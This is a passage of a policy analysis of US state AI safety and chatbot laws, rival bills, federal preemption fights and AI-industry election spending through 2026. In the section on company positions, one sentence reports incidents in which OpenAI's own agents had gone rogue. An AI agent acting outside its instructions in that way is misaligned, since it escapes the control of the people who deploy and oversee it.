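Counting only the three laws makes the template look more successful than it is. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, closely follows SB 53, with the same revenue test and optional outside audits. Democrats control the governorship and both chambers there, as they do in the three states with laws. Yet the bill had not passed by June 2026, when CSIS completed its comparison, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only California, New York and Illinois as states with such laws in October.

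Michigan's H.B. 4668, from Republican Representative Sarah Lightner, is more demanding. It would require outside audits and cover models that cost as little as $5 million to train if the developer had spent $100 million in total over the past year. CSIS described the bill as far from final approval and thought legislators might soften it.

A mild bill modeled on California's SB 53 can therefore stall even where one party controls the government. One close copy and one stricter bill have both stalled, but two cases are too few to tell whether resembling SB 53 improves a bill's chances.

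States have also adopted another approach besides the template. Virginia and Connecticut enacted laws built around independent organizations that verify AI systems, an idea that California's unsuccessful SB 813 had proposed.

### Did the failed bills help, or did the later ones ask for less?

The best evidence that SB 1047 helped later bills is the expert report, which Newsom commissioned because he had vetoed the bill. Wiener then used the report to write a bill Newsom would sign, which links the two bills more directly than similar wording would. The audit requirement may also be evidence. It appeared in SB 1047, the Illinois bill of 2025 and the original RAISE Act, none of which became law in that form, before Illinois enacted it in 2026.

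The people involved overlapped as well. CSIS notes that key state legislators coordinated their work, and that many of the same researchers, advocacy groups and companies took part in each debate. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. But this overlap makes it harder to credit SB 1047 with the ideas. The 10²⁶ threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and leading companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the veto, to publish safety frameworks, so legislators could have written something like SB 53 from those sources alone.

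The three states' laws also mostly fit together, as one would expect if the states were learning from each other. A company can comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point, which means reporting incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk, and hiring an auditor every year. Crowell & Moring call the result "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so large developers can hardly avoid these laws.

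Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), however, say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois adds to "an emerging patchwork", and R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes the spread of frontier mandates as a problem in itself. A company does have to deal with agencies in three states, and a single mistake could lead to fines in more than one of them. Still, these differences are small compared with those between a federal floor and a federal ceiling. R Street's complaint is stronger for AI law as a whole, because states also have separate rules on subjects such as pricing algorithms.

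There is at least as much evidence that the bills converged because their sponsors made concessions. In both California and New York, the legislature passed a stricter bill and the governor would not accept it as written. Sponsors then removed provisions limiting what a company could build or release and kept those requiring it to disclose what it was doing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* finds that much of SB 53 makes companies do what they already claimed to be doing. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers modeled their bill on the other two "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

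The pattern goes beyond frontier safety. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that after governors vetoed or derailed broad AI bills, including ones on biased systems, state legislators came back with narrower ones.

A milder law isn't necessarily worse. The American Enterprise Institute's report argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But the dropped provisions could have mattered. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because the model could find security flaws. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and that another company might have released the model. The original RAISE Act would have addressed that situation.

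Weakening can't be the whole explanation, because the audit requirement in Illinois goes beyond both earlier laws. The requirement is modest. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors check a company against its own standards. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. Even so, industry opposition had helped remove audits from the RAISE Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a bill containing them only months after Hochul signed that act.

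The milder laws in California and New York may have made it easier for Illinois to pass a stricter one, because companies that already have to publish a safety framework have less to lose from an audit of it. But concern about AI had also grown by the spring of 2026, partly because of Mythos, and Illinois might have required audits that year even without the earlier laws.

The two explanations are compatible, and together they seem about right. SB 1047's failure showed Wiener what the governor would not sign, so he learned mostly what to leave out. It is harder to tell whether California would have had a law sooner if he had proposed something like SB 53 in 2024. It might have, which would mean the stricter bill delayed the law by a year. But SB 53 may have looked reasonable only because people compared it with SB 1047, as the Reason Foundation did. That would be a radical flank effect, though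 one think tank's comment is weak evidence for it.

The lock-in effect could also make it hard for states to go beyond the template. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the three states' rules into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Under such a law, a fourth state could not add its own requirement the way Illinois did.

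## What happens when rival AI bills meet in one state?

The contest in Illinois ended in a single negotiated law, but contests in California and Colorado ended in other ways. One governor signed the milder of two bills and vetoed the stricter one. Two sponsors merged their ballot measures, then abandoned the merged measure. Colorado's rival bills produced only a delay. A California bill that stalled in 2025 passed a year later as an addition to the law that had passed ahead of it.

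Most of these proposals concern children's chatbots or automated decisions about people, rather than catastrophic risk. But some of the same legislators and companies also fought over frontier bills, so how they bargained is still informative.

### California's governor picks one of two chatbot bills

In September 2025 the California legislature passed two bills about companion chatbots, AI systems that can keep up something like a friendship or romance with a user. Two legislative analyses, California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) and Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), describe what the bills required:

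| | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Sen. Steve Padilla (Democrat) | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (Democrat) |
| Could children use companion chatbots? | Yes, with safeguards | Only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms |
| Main provisions | A plan for responding to suicidal users, notice that the chatbot is AI, and a reminder to minors every three hours to take a break | The harms included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, erotic exchanges, and unsupervised therapy |
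| Governor's decision | Signed | Vetoed |

A company could have complied with both bills. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped Governor Newsom would sign both, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

Interest groups treated the bills as alternatives. Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, came to support SB 243 as a substitute for AB 1064. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, withdrew its support for SB 243 shortly before final passage because it thought negotiators had weakened the bill. TechNet, another trade group, opposed both.

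Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, hours after signing SB 243, Newsday (2025) reported. He wrote that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, as trade groups had also argued. A coalition led by CCIA argued that an ordinary answer about losing weight could encourage a child's eating disorder, so no general-purpose chatbot could be sure of passing the bill's test. Bauer-Kahan had already narrowed the bill, but CCIA (2025) told the governor that the amendments left many of its concerns unresolved.

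AB 1064 would probably have failed even without SB 243. Newsom objected mainly to the text of AB 1064, and a year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047 even though he had no milder frontier bill to sign instead. SB 243 did make the veto easier to defend. In his veto message, Newsom cited it as proof that he had acted and promised to build on it with another bill in 2026.

The rivalry may have helped SB 243. Two trade groups switched to supporting SB 243, the milder bill, while the stricter one was advancing, which is what the radical flank effect predicts. The evidence for that effect is stronger here than for SB 53. But the trade groups had another reason to change their minds, because SB 243 was also getting weaker: it lost a requirement for outside audits and gained exemptions for video games and smart speakers.

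### OpenAI and Common Sense Media merge their ballot measures

After the veto, Common Sense's chief advocacy officer said the group needed to better understand Newsom's concerns, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The group therefore tried to bypass him that fall by filing a ballot measure with provisions similar to AB 1064's. Californians can put a proposed law to a statewide vote if they collect enough signatures.

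In December, OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely repeated SB 243. CalMatters (2026) reported that under both measures, the one with the most "yes" votes would win. OpenAI's measure would have changed little by itself, so its main effect could have been to stop the stricter one from becoming law. Critics called it manipulative for that reason.

The two sponsors merged their measures on January 9, 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) called the result the most comprehensive effort on children's AI safety in the country. Each side had given something up:

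- Common Sense dropped a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, and a ban on student smartphones in schools.
- OpenAI accepted duties that went well beyond SB 243. Companies would have to estimate users' ages, submit to independent child-safety audits, stop targeting advertising at children, and prevent chatbots from simulating romance with them.

The deal was a change of position for OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 only months earlier, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. But other groups that had supported AB 1064 had no part in the deal and disliked it. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers with their objections.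 They thought the measure would exempt AI companies from existing protections and that its definition of "severe harms" was too narrow to include emotional distress.

CITED's John Bennett also worried that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters had approved it. He said advocates usually start with a very strong ballot measure and use it to bargain with the legislature, whereas Common Sense had made its concessions first. Padilla called the merger a significant breakthrough, but he too thought lawmakers should handle the subject because a ballot measure would be hard to update.

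Common Sense and OpenAI halted their campaign, and the legislature took up the subject instead with two parallel bills, SB 1119 from Padilla and AB 2023 from Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, both bills were meant to build on the framework in the merged measure. Common Sense had backed the legislators' effort in March in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026).

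Padilla and Bauer-Kahan each carried a separate bill in 2025, but in 2026 they avoided giving the governor a choice between bills. The Senate set AB 2023 aside at Padilla's request on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026), and the Assembly passed SB 1119 the next day. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists Bauer-Kahan and Wicks among the bill's authors.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, with OpenAI's support. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The July version set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, which only a parent could change. It covered many of the same harms as AB 1064, but addressed Newsom's objection to that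 earlier bill because it required companies to take measures against the harms instead of keeping children away from any chatbot that might cause them.

California would probably have passed some law on children's chatbots in 2026 without the ballot measures. Newsom had promised one, and lawsuits over teenagers' suicides kept the subject in the news. The measures seem to have affected what the law said and who supported it more than whether it passed. OpenAI had publicly accepted audits and age checks in January, so by summer it would have had trouble attacking a bill that contained them.

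If Common Sense had not filed first, OpenAI would have had little reason to sponsor a measure that mostly repeated existing law. Without OpenAI's rival measure, Common Sense might have kept its stricter text and used it to bargain with the legislature, as Bennett would have preferred. That could have led to a stronger law or another veto.

### Colorado's rival bills produce a delay

Colorado's legislature was trying to rewrite a law it had already passed. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 regulated the use of AI in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Companies would have had to manage the risk of discrimination, assess their systems' effects and report problems to the attorney general. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act reluctantly and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's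 *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

The status quo in Colorado favored supporters of regulation because a demanding law would take effect on a fixed date if legislators could not agree. In most contests over AI bills, companies face no new rules when legislators fail to agree.

The first attempt to revise the act failed in the regular session of 2025. A bill that followed a task force's recommendations would have amended and delayed the act, according to Andrews in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. Talks fell through, and the legislature adjourned in May without changing the act. Polis then added the subject to an August special session he had called mainly to deal with a budget shortfall of about $1 billion, Kiowa County Press reported.

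Legislators filed four bills for the special session. Two had Republican sponsors and little chance of passing in the Democratic-controlled legislature, according to MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado’s AI Law*. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, an architect of the 2024 act, backed the third, and a more moderate bipartisan group backed the fourth.

In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon counts more than 150 lobbyists who worked on the bills. Supporters of the act failed to add joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover full damages from any one of the companies responsible, and opponents failed to gut the act. Businesses also disagreed among themselves, and LexBlog called the technology and business lobby "fractured".

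Lawmakers cut both main bills down until they only postponed the act. Rodriguez's side first offered a three-month delay, and the final bill moved the date by five months, to June 30, 2026. The House first voted for October 1 but accepted the Senate's date and passed the bill 48 to 14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). The bill kept its original title, "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", but the summary in Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) mentions only the new date.

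A delay was probably almost everyone's second choice. Critics preferred it to letting the act take effect in February, and defenders preferred it to a rewrite they disliked. Both sides could also hope for a better result when legislators returned in January for another session. But the delay made it easier to hold out, which tends to prolong a war of attrition.

Having several bills probably did not cause the failure. Negotiators had already spent about a year on the problem, and the bill that came out of the earlier task force had failed too. If only one of the main bills had been introduced in August, its opponents could still have refused to vote for it and asked for more time.

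**What replaced the act.** In October 2025 Polis set up a working group that included legislators and the attorney general's office. The group published a proposal in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it nearly word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Rodriguez was a sponsor of the resulting bill, SB 26-189, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old act would have taken effect.

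The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it takes effect in January 2027 unless a court case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Companies must tell people when they use such a tool, and people have the right to correct information and appeal a decision. The law drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the required bias audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026), so the agreement gave the act's critics much of what they wanted.

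The critics probably did well in part because the old act had become harder to defend, and any supporters who expected their position to get worse had good reason to settle. In December 2025, while the working group was meeting, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) reported that a large technology company cited the act among its reasons for deciding to leave Colorado. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* reported that the AI company xAI challenged the act in court and that the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer.

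### SB 813 stops competing and passes

SB 813 was closer to frontier safety than the other bills. Senator Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, introduced it in 2025. His office's *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* described it as a "third-way" model of regulation. The state would designate independent verification organizations, private bodies that set standards and check AI systems against them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those who met the standards would get limited protection from lawsuits. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* described this as a possible alternative to heavy-handed regulation.

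The Senate Judiciary Committee approved SB 813 10 to 0 in April 2025, but the next committee did not vote on it until January 2026. SB 53 became law in between, but there is little sign that it displaced SB 813. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for SB 813 in the Judiciary Committee, and the two bills could have operated side by side.

Opposition from both industry and advocacy groups better explains the stall. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, CITED, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California as opponents. Lawyers who sue companies on behalf of consumers had an obvious reason to dislike protection from lawsuits. The only supporters listed were Fathom, which sponsored the bill, and 21 individuals.

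In June 2026, McNerney and Bauer-Kahan agreed to amend their bills to work together, as Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* announced. Her bill, AB 1405, would create a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 changed a great deal on the way to passage:

| | 2025 version | June 2026 version | Law signed in September 2026 |
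|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards? | Independent verifiers | A new state commission | Verifiers, which report their methods to the state |
| Who designates verifiers? | The state | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | The existing Government Operations Agency |
| Legal benefit of passing a check | Limited protection from lawsuits | None stated | Courts may consider an audit, but it doesn't settle the case |
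| Link to AB 1405 | None | SB 813 takes effect only if AB 1405 passes | None in the text, but the governor signed both bills |

By July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the consumer groups as opponents, and several child-safety and AI safety groups had joined the supporters. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that a seven-member commission could not have enough expertise to write standards for every industry. Legislators later removed the commission from the bill.

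The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Senate agreed to the changes 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the bill on September 9.

The final law requires very little of AI companies. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. The agency has until January 2028 to set its criteria for verifiers. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), AB 1405 gives the agency another year to set up the registry, after which unregistered firms may not sell the audits the law covers.

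SB 813 would probably have stalled in 2025 even if SB 53 had failed, because opponents objected to SB 813's own provisions. SB 53 became law without requiring outside audits, which may have helped SB 813 in 2026, since SB 813 and AB 1405 offered a way to check companies' compliance. But SB 813 might have found more support that year anyway, because concern about AI had grown and Anthropic had begun to call for mandatory outside testing.

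The two laws could also make a future audit requirement easier to pass. Since 2025, California legislators had proposed independent audits in at least five bills, including SB 53 and both chatbot bills, but dropped the audits from most of them. Trade groups argued that AI auditing lacked professional standards and that auditors needed oversight. If the registry works, legislators will be able to cite it in response.

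### Deadlines, defaults and brokers

The act's February 2026 start date did not force an agreement in Colorado because legislators could change it. California's legislature could not move its deadline of August 31, 2026, when its two-year session ended and unfinished bills died. SB 813 and SB 1119 both cleared their last major votes in the final two days. This timing is only weak evidence that the deadline produced the agreements, since California legislators pass many bills in the last days of a session and both bills had broad support by then.

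What happens without an agreement seems to matter more. OpenAI bargained with Common Sense when voters might otherwise have approved a stricter measure, and Colorado businesses bargained when a stricter law was about to take effect. The trade groups fighting AB 1064 were in a better position because they could ask for a veto knowing that, at worst, they would have to comply with SB 243. A threat of stricter rules can therefore get companies to bargain, although in Colorado it also led to a much weaker law.

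A broker trusted by both sides can help. Bauer-Kahan was well placed to combine bills in California because she wrote or co-wrote several of them and chaired the Assembly committee that heard SB 813 and SB 1119. Common Sense tried on its own to settle the chatbot dispute with OpenAI, but its allies had not agreed to let it negotiate for them. The federal privacy bill of 2022 ran into a similar problem with California's members.

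Having a broker was not enough in Colorado, where the earlier task force met for about a year without success. The second group had a stronger position, partly because Polis backed its proposal and could veto a bill that departed from it. Newsom had similar influence over the chatbot bills. His staff advised on the final amendments to SB 243, and the legislators who wrote SB 1119 could see from his veto message what to avoid.

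## How does the AI industry's push for federal preemption affect passage?

Companies in California and Colorado bargained when they faced something worse than the deal on offer. State laws can similarly push an industry to bargain in Congress. Once several states have regulated a company, it may ask for a federal law that displaces theirs, even if it would prefer no regulation. But many legislators object to displacing state laws. So far, preemption has probably lost federal AI bills more votes than it has won, though a bill without it might have done no better.

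### Why an industry might ask for regulation

Inconsistent state rules could lead an industry to lobby for a uniform federal one. *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) calls this idea defensive preemption theory and credits it to Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985). The paper adds that state laws can also lead environmental groups to seek a federal law, because winning in a few states doesn't solve a problem that crosses state lines. When both sides want a federal law at the same time, the states have hit what the paper calls "the regulatory sweet spot".

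Preemption can make a federal law acceptable to both AI companies and safety groups. Suppose five states each pass an AI safety law. Each law costs the companies 3 but is worth only 2 to safety groups, because some of the compliance work is duplicated and protects nobody. A federal law of strictness *s* costs the companies *s* and is worth *s* to safety groups. If it replaces the state laws, the companies gain when *s* is below 15 and safety groups gain when *s* is above 10, so both would accept a law between 10 and 15. If the state laws stay in force, the companies save nothing and oppose any federal law.

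A deal is possible only because of the duplication. If the state laws were so similar that each cost the companies only 2.2, the companies would accept nothing stricter than 11.

Expectations matter too, since preemption also blocks laws that states haven't passed yet. If safety groups expect ten states to legislate, they will want a federal law worth at least 20. If the companies expect to hold that number to five, they will accept a law worth no more than 15, so no federal law will satisfy both. State laws therefore make the companies want a federal law more, but also lead safety groups to ask for more in return.

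### Cars, spam and the climate

Elliott and his coauthors based their argument on early federal air pollution laws, which they thought carmakers and the soft coal industry had supported partly to avoid stricter and inconsistent state rules. California required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 models. Carmakers had resisted regulation, but other states were considering their own standards, and a car built for one state might have been illegal in another. In 1965 Congress authorized national standards, which applied from the 1968 models. The Air Quality Act of 1967 then barred states from setting their own standards for new cars, except that California could apply for a waiver to keep stricter ones. A House committee tried to weaken this exception, but California's members got it restored on the floor.

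*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) instead attributes the air pollution laws to older industrial states, which were already moving toward regulation and wanted to impose minimum standards on less developed states because those states would otherwise have had a competitive advantage. Both explanations could be right, since national minimum standards for factories and a ceiling on car rules served different interests.

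The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is a clearer example of defensive preemption. By then, more than 30 states had laws on unsolicited commercial email. In September 2003, California enacted one of the strictest, which would have required recipients' advance consent and let them sue for $1,000 per message. The Senate passed a federal bill 97 to 0 in October, and President George W. Bush signed the final version on December 16. The federal act took effect on January 1, 2004, the same day California's law was due to take effect.

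The federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 favored marketers. It lets them send email until the recipient opts out, gives individual recipients no right to sue, and displaces state laws on commercial email except those against falsehood and deception. California's spam law probably affected when Congress acted more than whether it did, because Senators Conrad Burns and Ron Wyden had been proposing spam bills since 2000 and complaints about spam were widespread. The House also had two rival bills, but their sponsors agreed on a common text that November, helped by the fact that hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend spam.

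DeShazo and Freeman expected a similar sequence on climate change, because states had started to limit greenhouse gases and companies were asking for uniform rules. They thought Congress was likely to adopt a cap-and-trade system soon, which would limit total emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed such a bill 219 to 212 in 2009, but industry's wish for uniformity did not produce 60 votes in the Senate, which never voted on the bill. Congress has not enacted one since. Johnston attributes the failure to the economic losses that most states would have faced in the short and medium term.

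### The moratorium of 2025

The AI industry's allies in Congress began by asking for preemption with no federal safety rules in return. In May 2025 the House passed its budget reconciliation bill by one vote, with a provision to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Provisions in a reconciliation bill have to concern the budget, so Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee linked the pause to federal money. Its first text tied the pause to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

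This satisfied the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what reconciliation bills may contain, but it gave opponents another reason to object. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some did not want to risk popular internet grants. Inside Privacy listed 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents.

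Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the objectors. She worried that the moratorium might block state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt certain kinds of state law. But the exemptions would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics argued that companies could use this clause against the laws the deal was supposed to protect.

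Blackburn abandoned the compromise within a day. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said on the Senate floor, as IAPP reported. She listed bills on privacy and AI fakes that Congress had failed to pass while states had acted. She and Maria Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, which passed 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote, according to CFO Dive.

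The tally overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz voted to remove the provision he had written because he had already lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, only four Republicans were needed to remove it, and the rest had no reason to cast an unpopular vote that would not save it. The vote does show that supporters could not get a simple majority.

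People could oppose this moratorium without opposing every kind of preemption. Blackburn said Congress should first pass federal protections, such as a children's online safety law. Cantwell said the vote would let the parties work on a federal framework. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, later said the company opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative. The Carnegie Endowment thought the lack of an alternative had confused much of the debate, because people were arguing about two different questions: who should regulate AI, and whether anyone should.

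### From the defense bill to the White House framework

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defense act, and President Trump publicly urged Congress to pass a single federal standard. The defense act was an attractive choice because Congress passes one every year. But 36 state attorneys general objected, as did Democrats and some Republicans, and leaders never produced a text that enough members could support. The final bill, published in early December, did not include preemption.

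Opponents noticed preemption in both attempts to pass it as part of a large bill. This approach may have made them more suspicious, because they had little time to examine the wording.

Trump signed an executive order on December 11 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also directed two advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to write a recommendation for Congress.

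The order did not repeal any state law. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can do so. EPIC is right about the president, who can give orders to federal agencies but not to states. Its claim about agencies is slightly too broad, because their rules can displace state law where Congress has given them authority, though Congress has given no agency general authority over AI.

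The order could also have weakened the pressure for a federal law. In the example, companies accept a stricter federal law when they expect more state laws. If they think the Justice Department will get state laws struck down, they have less reason to accept a strict law from Congress. The order would mainly help supporters of a federal law by frightening defenders of state regulation into settling for less, as it may have helped to do in Colorado. Illinois, by contrast, enacted its frontier law seven months after the order.

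The recommendation Sacks and Kratsios prepared came out on March 20, 2026. A speaker quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described the three-page framework as very broad preemption combined with "very little in the way of federal policy". It would have Congress stop states from enforcing their rules on AI safety and discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, while legislators in states with AI laws objected. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) advised companies to keep preparing for state requirements because the framework changed no law.

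In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that offered much more. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page text would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Offered in exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
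| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws | Nothing on AI safety | Passed the House |
| Senate committee text, June 2025 | Ten-year pause tied to federal funding | $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure | Revised |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five-year pause | Exemptions for some state laws | Abandoned within a day |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Preemption, with no agreed text | Unsettled | Left out of the final bill |
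| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding threats, but no repeal | A recommendation to Congress | In effect, though it displaces no law by itself |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Broad preemption | A few brief federal policies | Not enacted |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development | Federal safety duties and audits | Not enacted |

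Except for the March framework, offers from supporters of preemption tended to become narrower and more generous, as one would expect when they learn what their opponents will not accept. In about a year, they went from offering no federal safety rules to a draft with audits.

### What the companies want

AI companies broadly agree that one national rule would be better than fifty state rules, but they disagree about what they would accept to get it. OpenAI's position has changed the most. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI bills for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government. That month its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, discussed the company's strategy for the new administration with Axios (2025). Axios noted that leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat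 China.

By June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wanted a "comprehensive federal framework" that would require a federal center to evaluate the most capable models. It supported preemption once such a framework was in place, and only for state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". This preemption is much narrower than what the White House wanted, because it would leave in place state laws on matters such as hiring discrimination.

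OpenAI went further on September 9, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. Until then, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He hoped states would converge on common rules that Congress could later adopt, which he called "reverse federalism". The post also backed independent audits in the Massachusetts frontier legislation and did not mention preemption.

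This could be a slow form of defensive preemption, in which a company helps states write similar laws and then asks Congress to replace them with one it already complies with. But OpenAI had other reasons. Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered some California bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, reported that OpenAI's call for national rules followed incidents in which its own agents had gone rogue, and that the company was preparing to go public. A company in that position might want to be seen supporting regulation even if no state had passed a law. A better test of OpenAI's motives would be whether it endorsed a federal floor that left stricter state laws in force.

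Anthropic also prefers a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but it wants more in return for preemption. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, including independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026).

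The two companies' stated conditions had become fairly similar by September, but their political spending had not. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two Axios articles, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), give each side's fundraising totals as of February and June.

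| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal ban on state rules |
| Major donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Reported fundraising | More than $125 million by February 2026 | More than $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
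| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic doubled its funding for Public First Action, the network's advocacy group, in July. The company said its donations could not be used to influence the election of any particular candidate (Axios, 2026), though they could still pay for policy advocacy.

### What the election money bought

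Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that one purpose of Leading the Future's spending is to punish legislators who push state AI rules. Bores was the obvious target because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act. He lost the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. So Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but did not get an opponent of regulation in his place. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an Intercept investigation.

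The network was more cautious after that. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported in October that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

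The two networks of AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the crypto and AI industries together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. White argues that crypto groups get much of their power in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the results have reduced that fear. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, which finished with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

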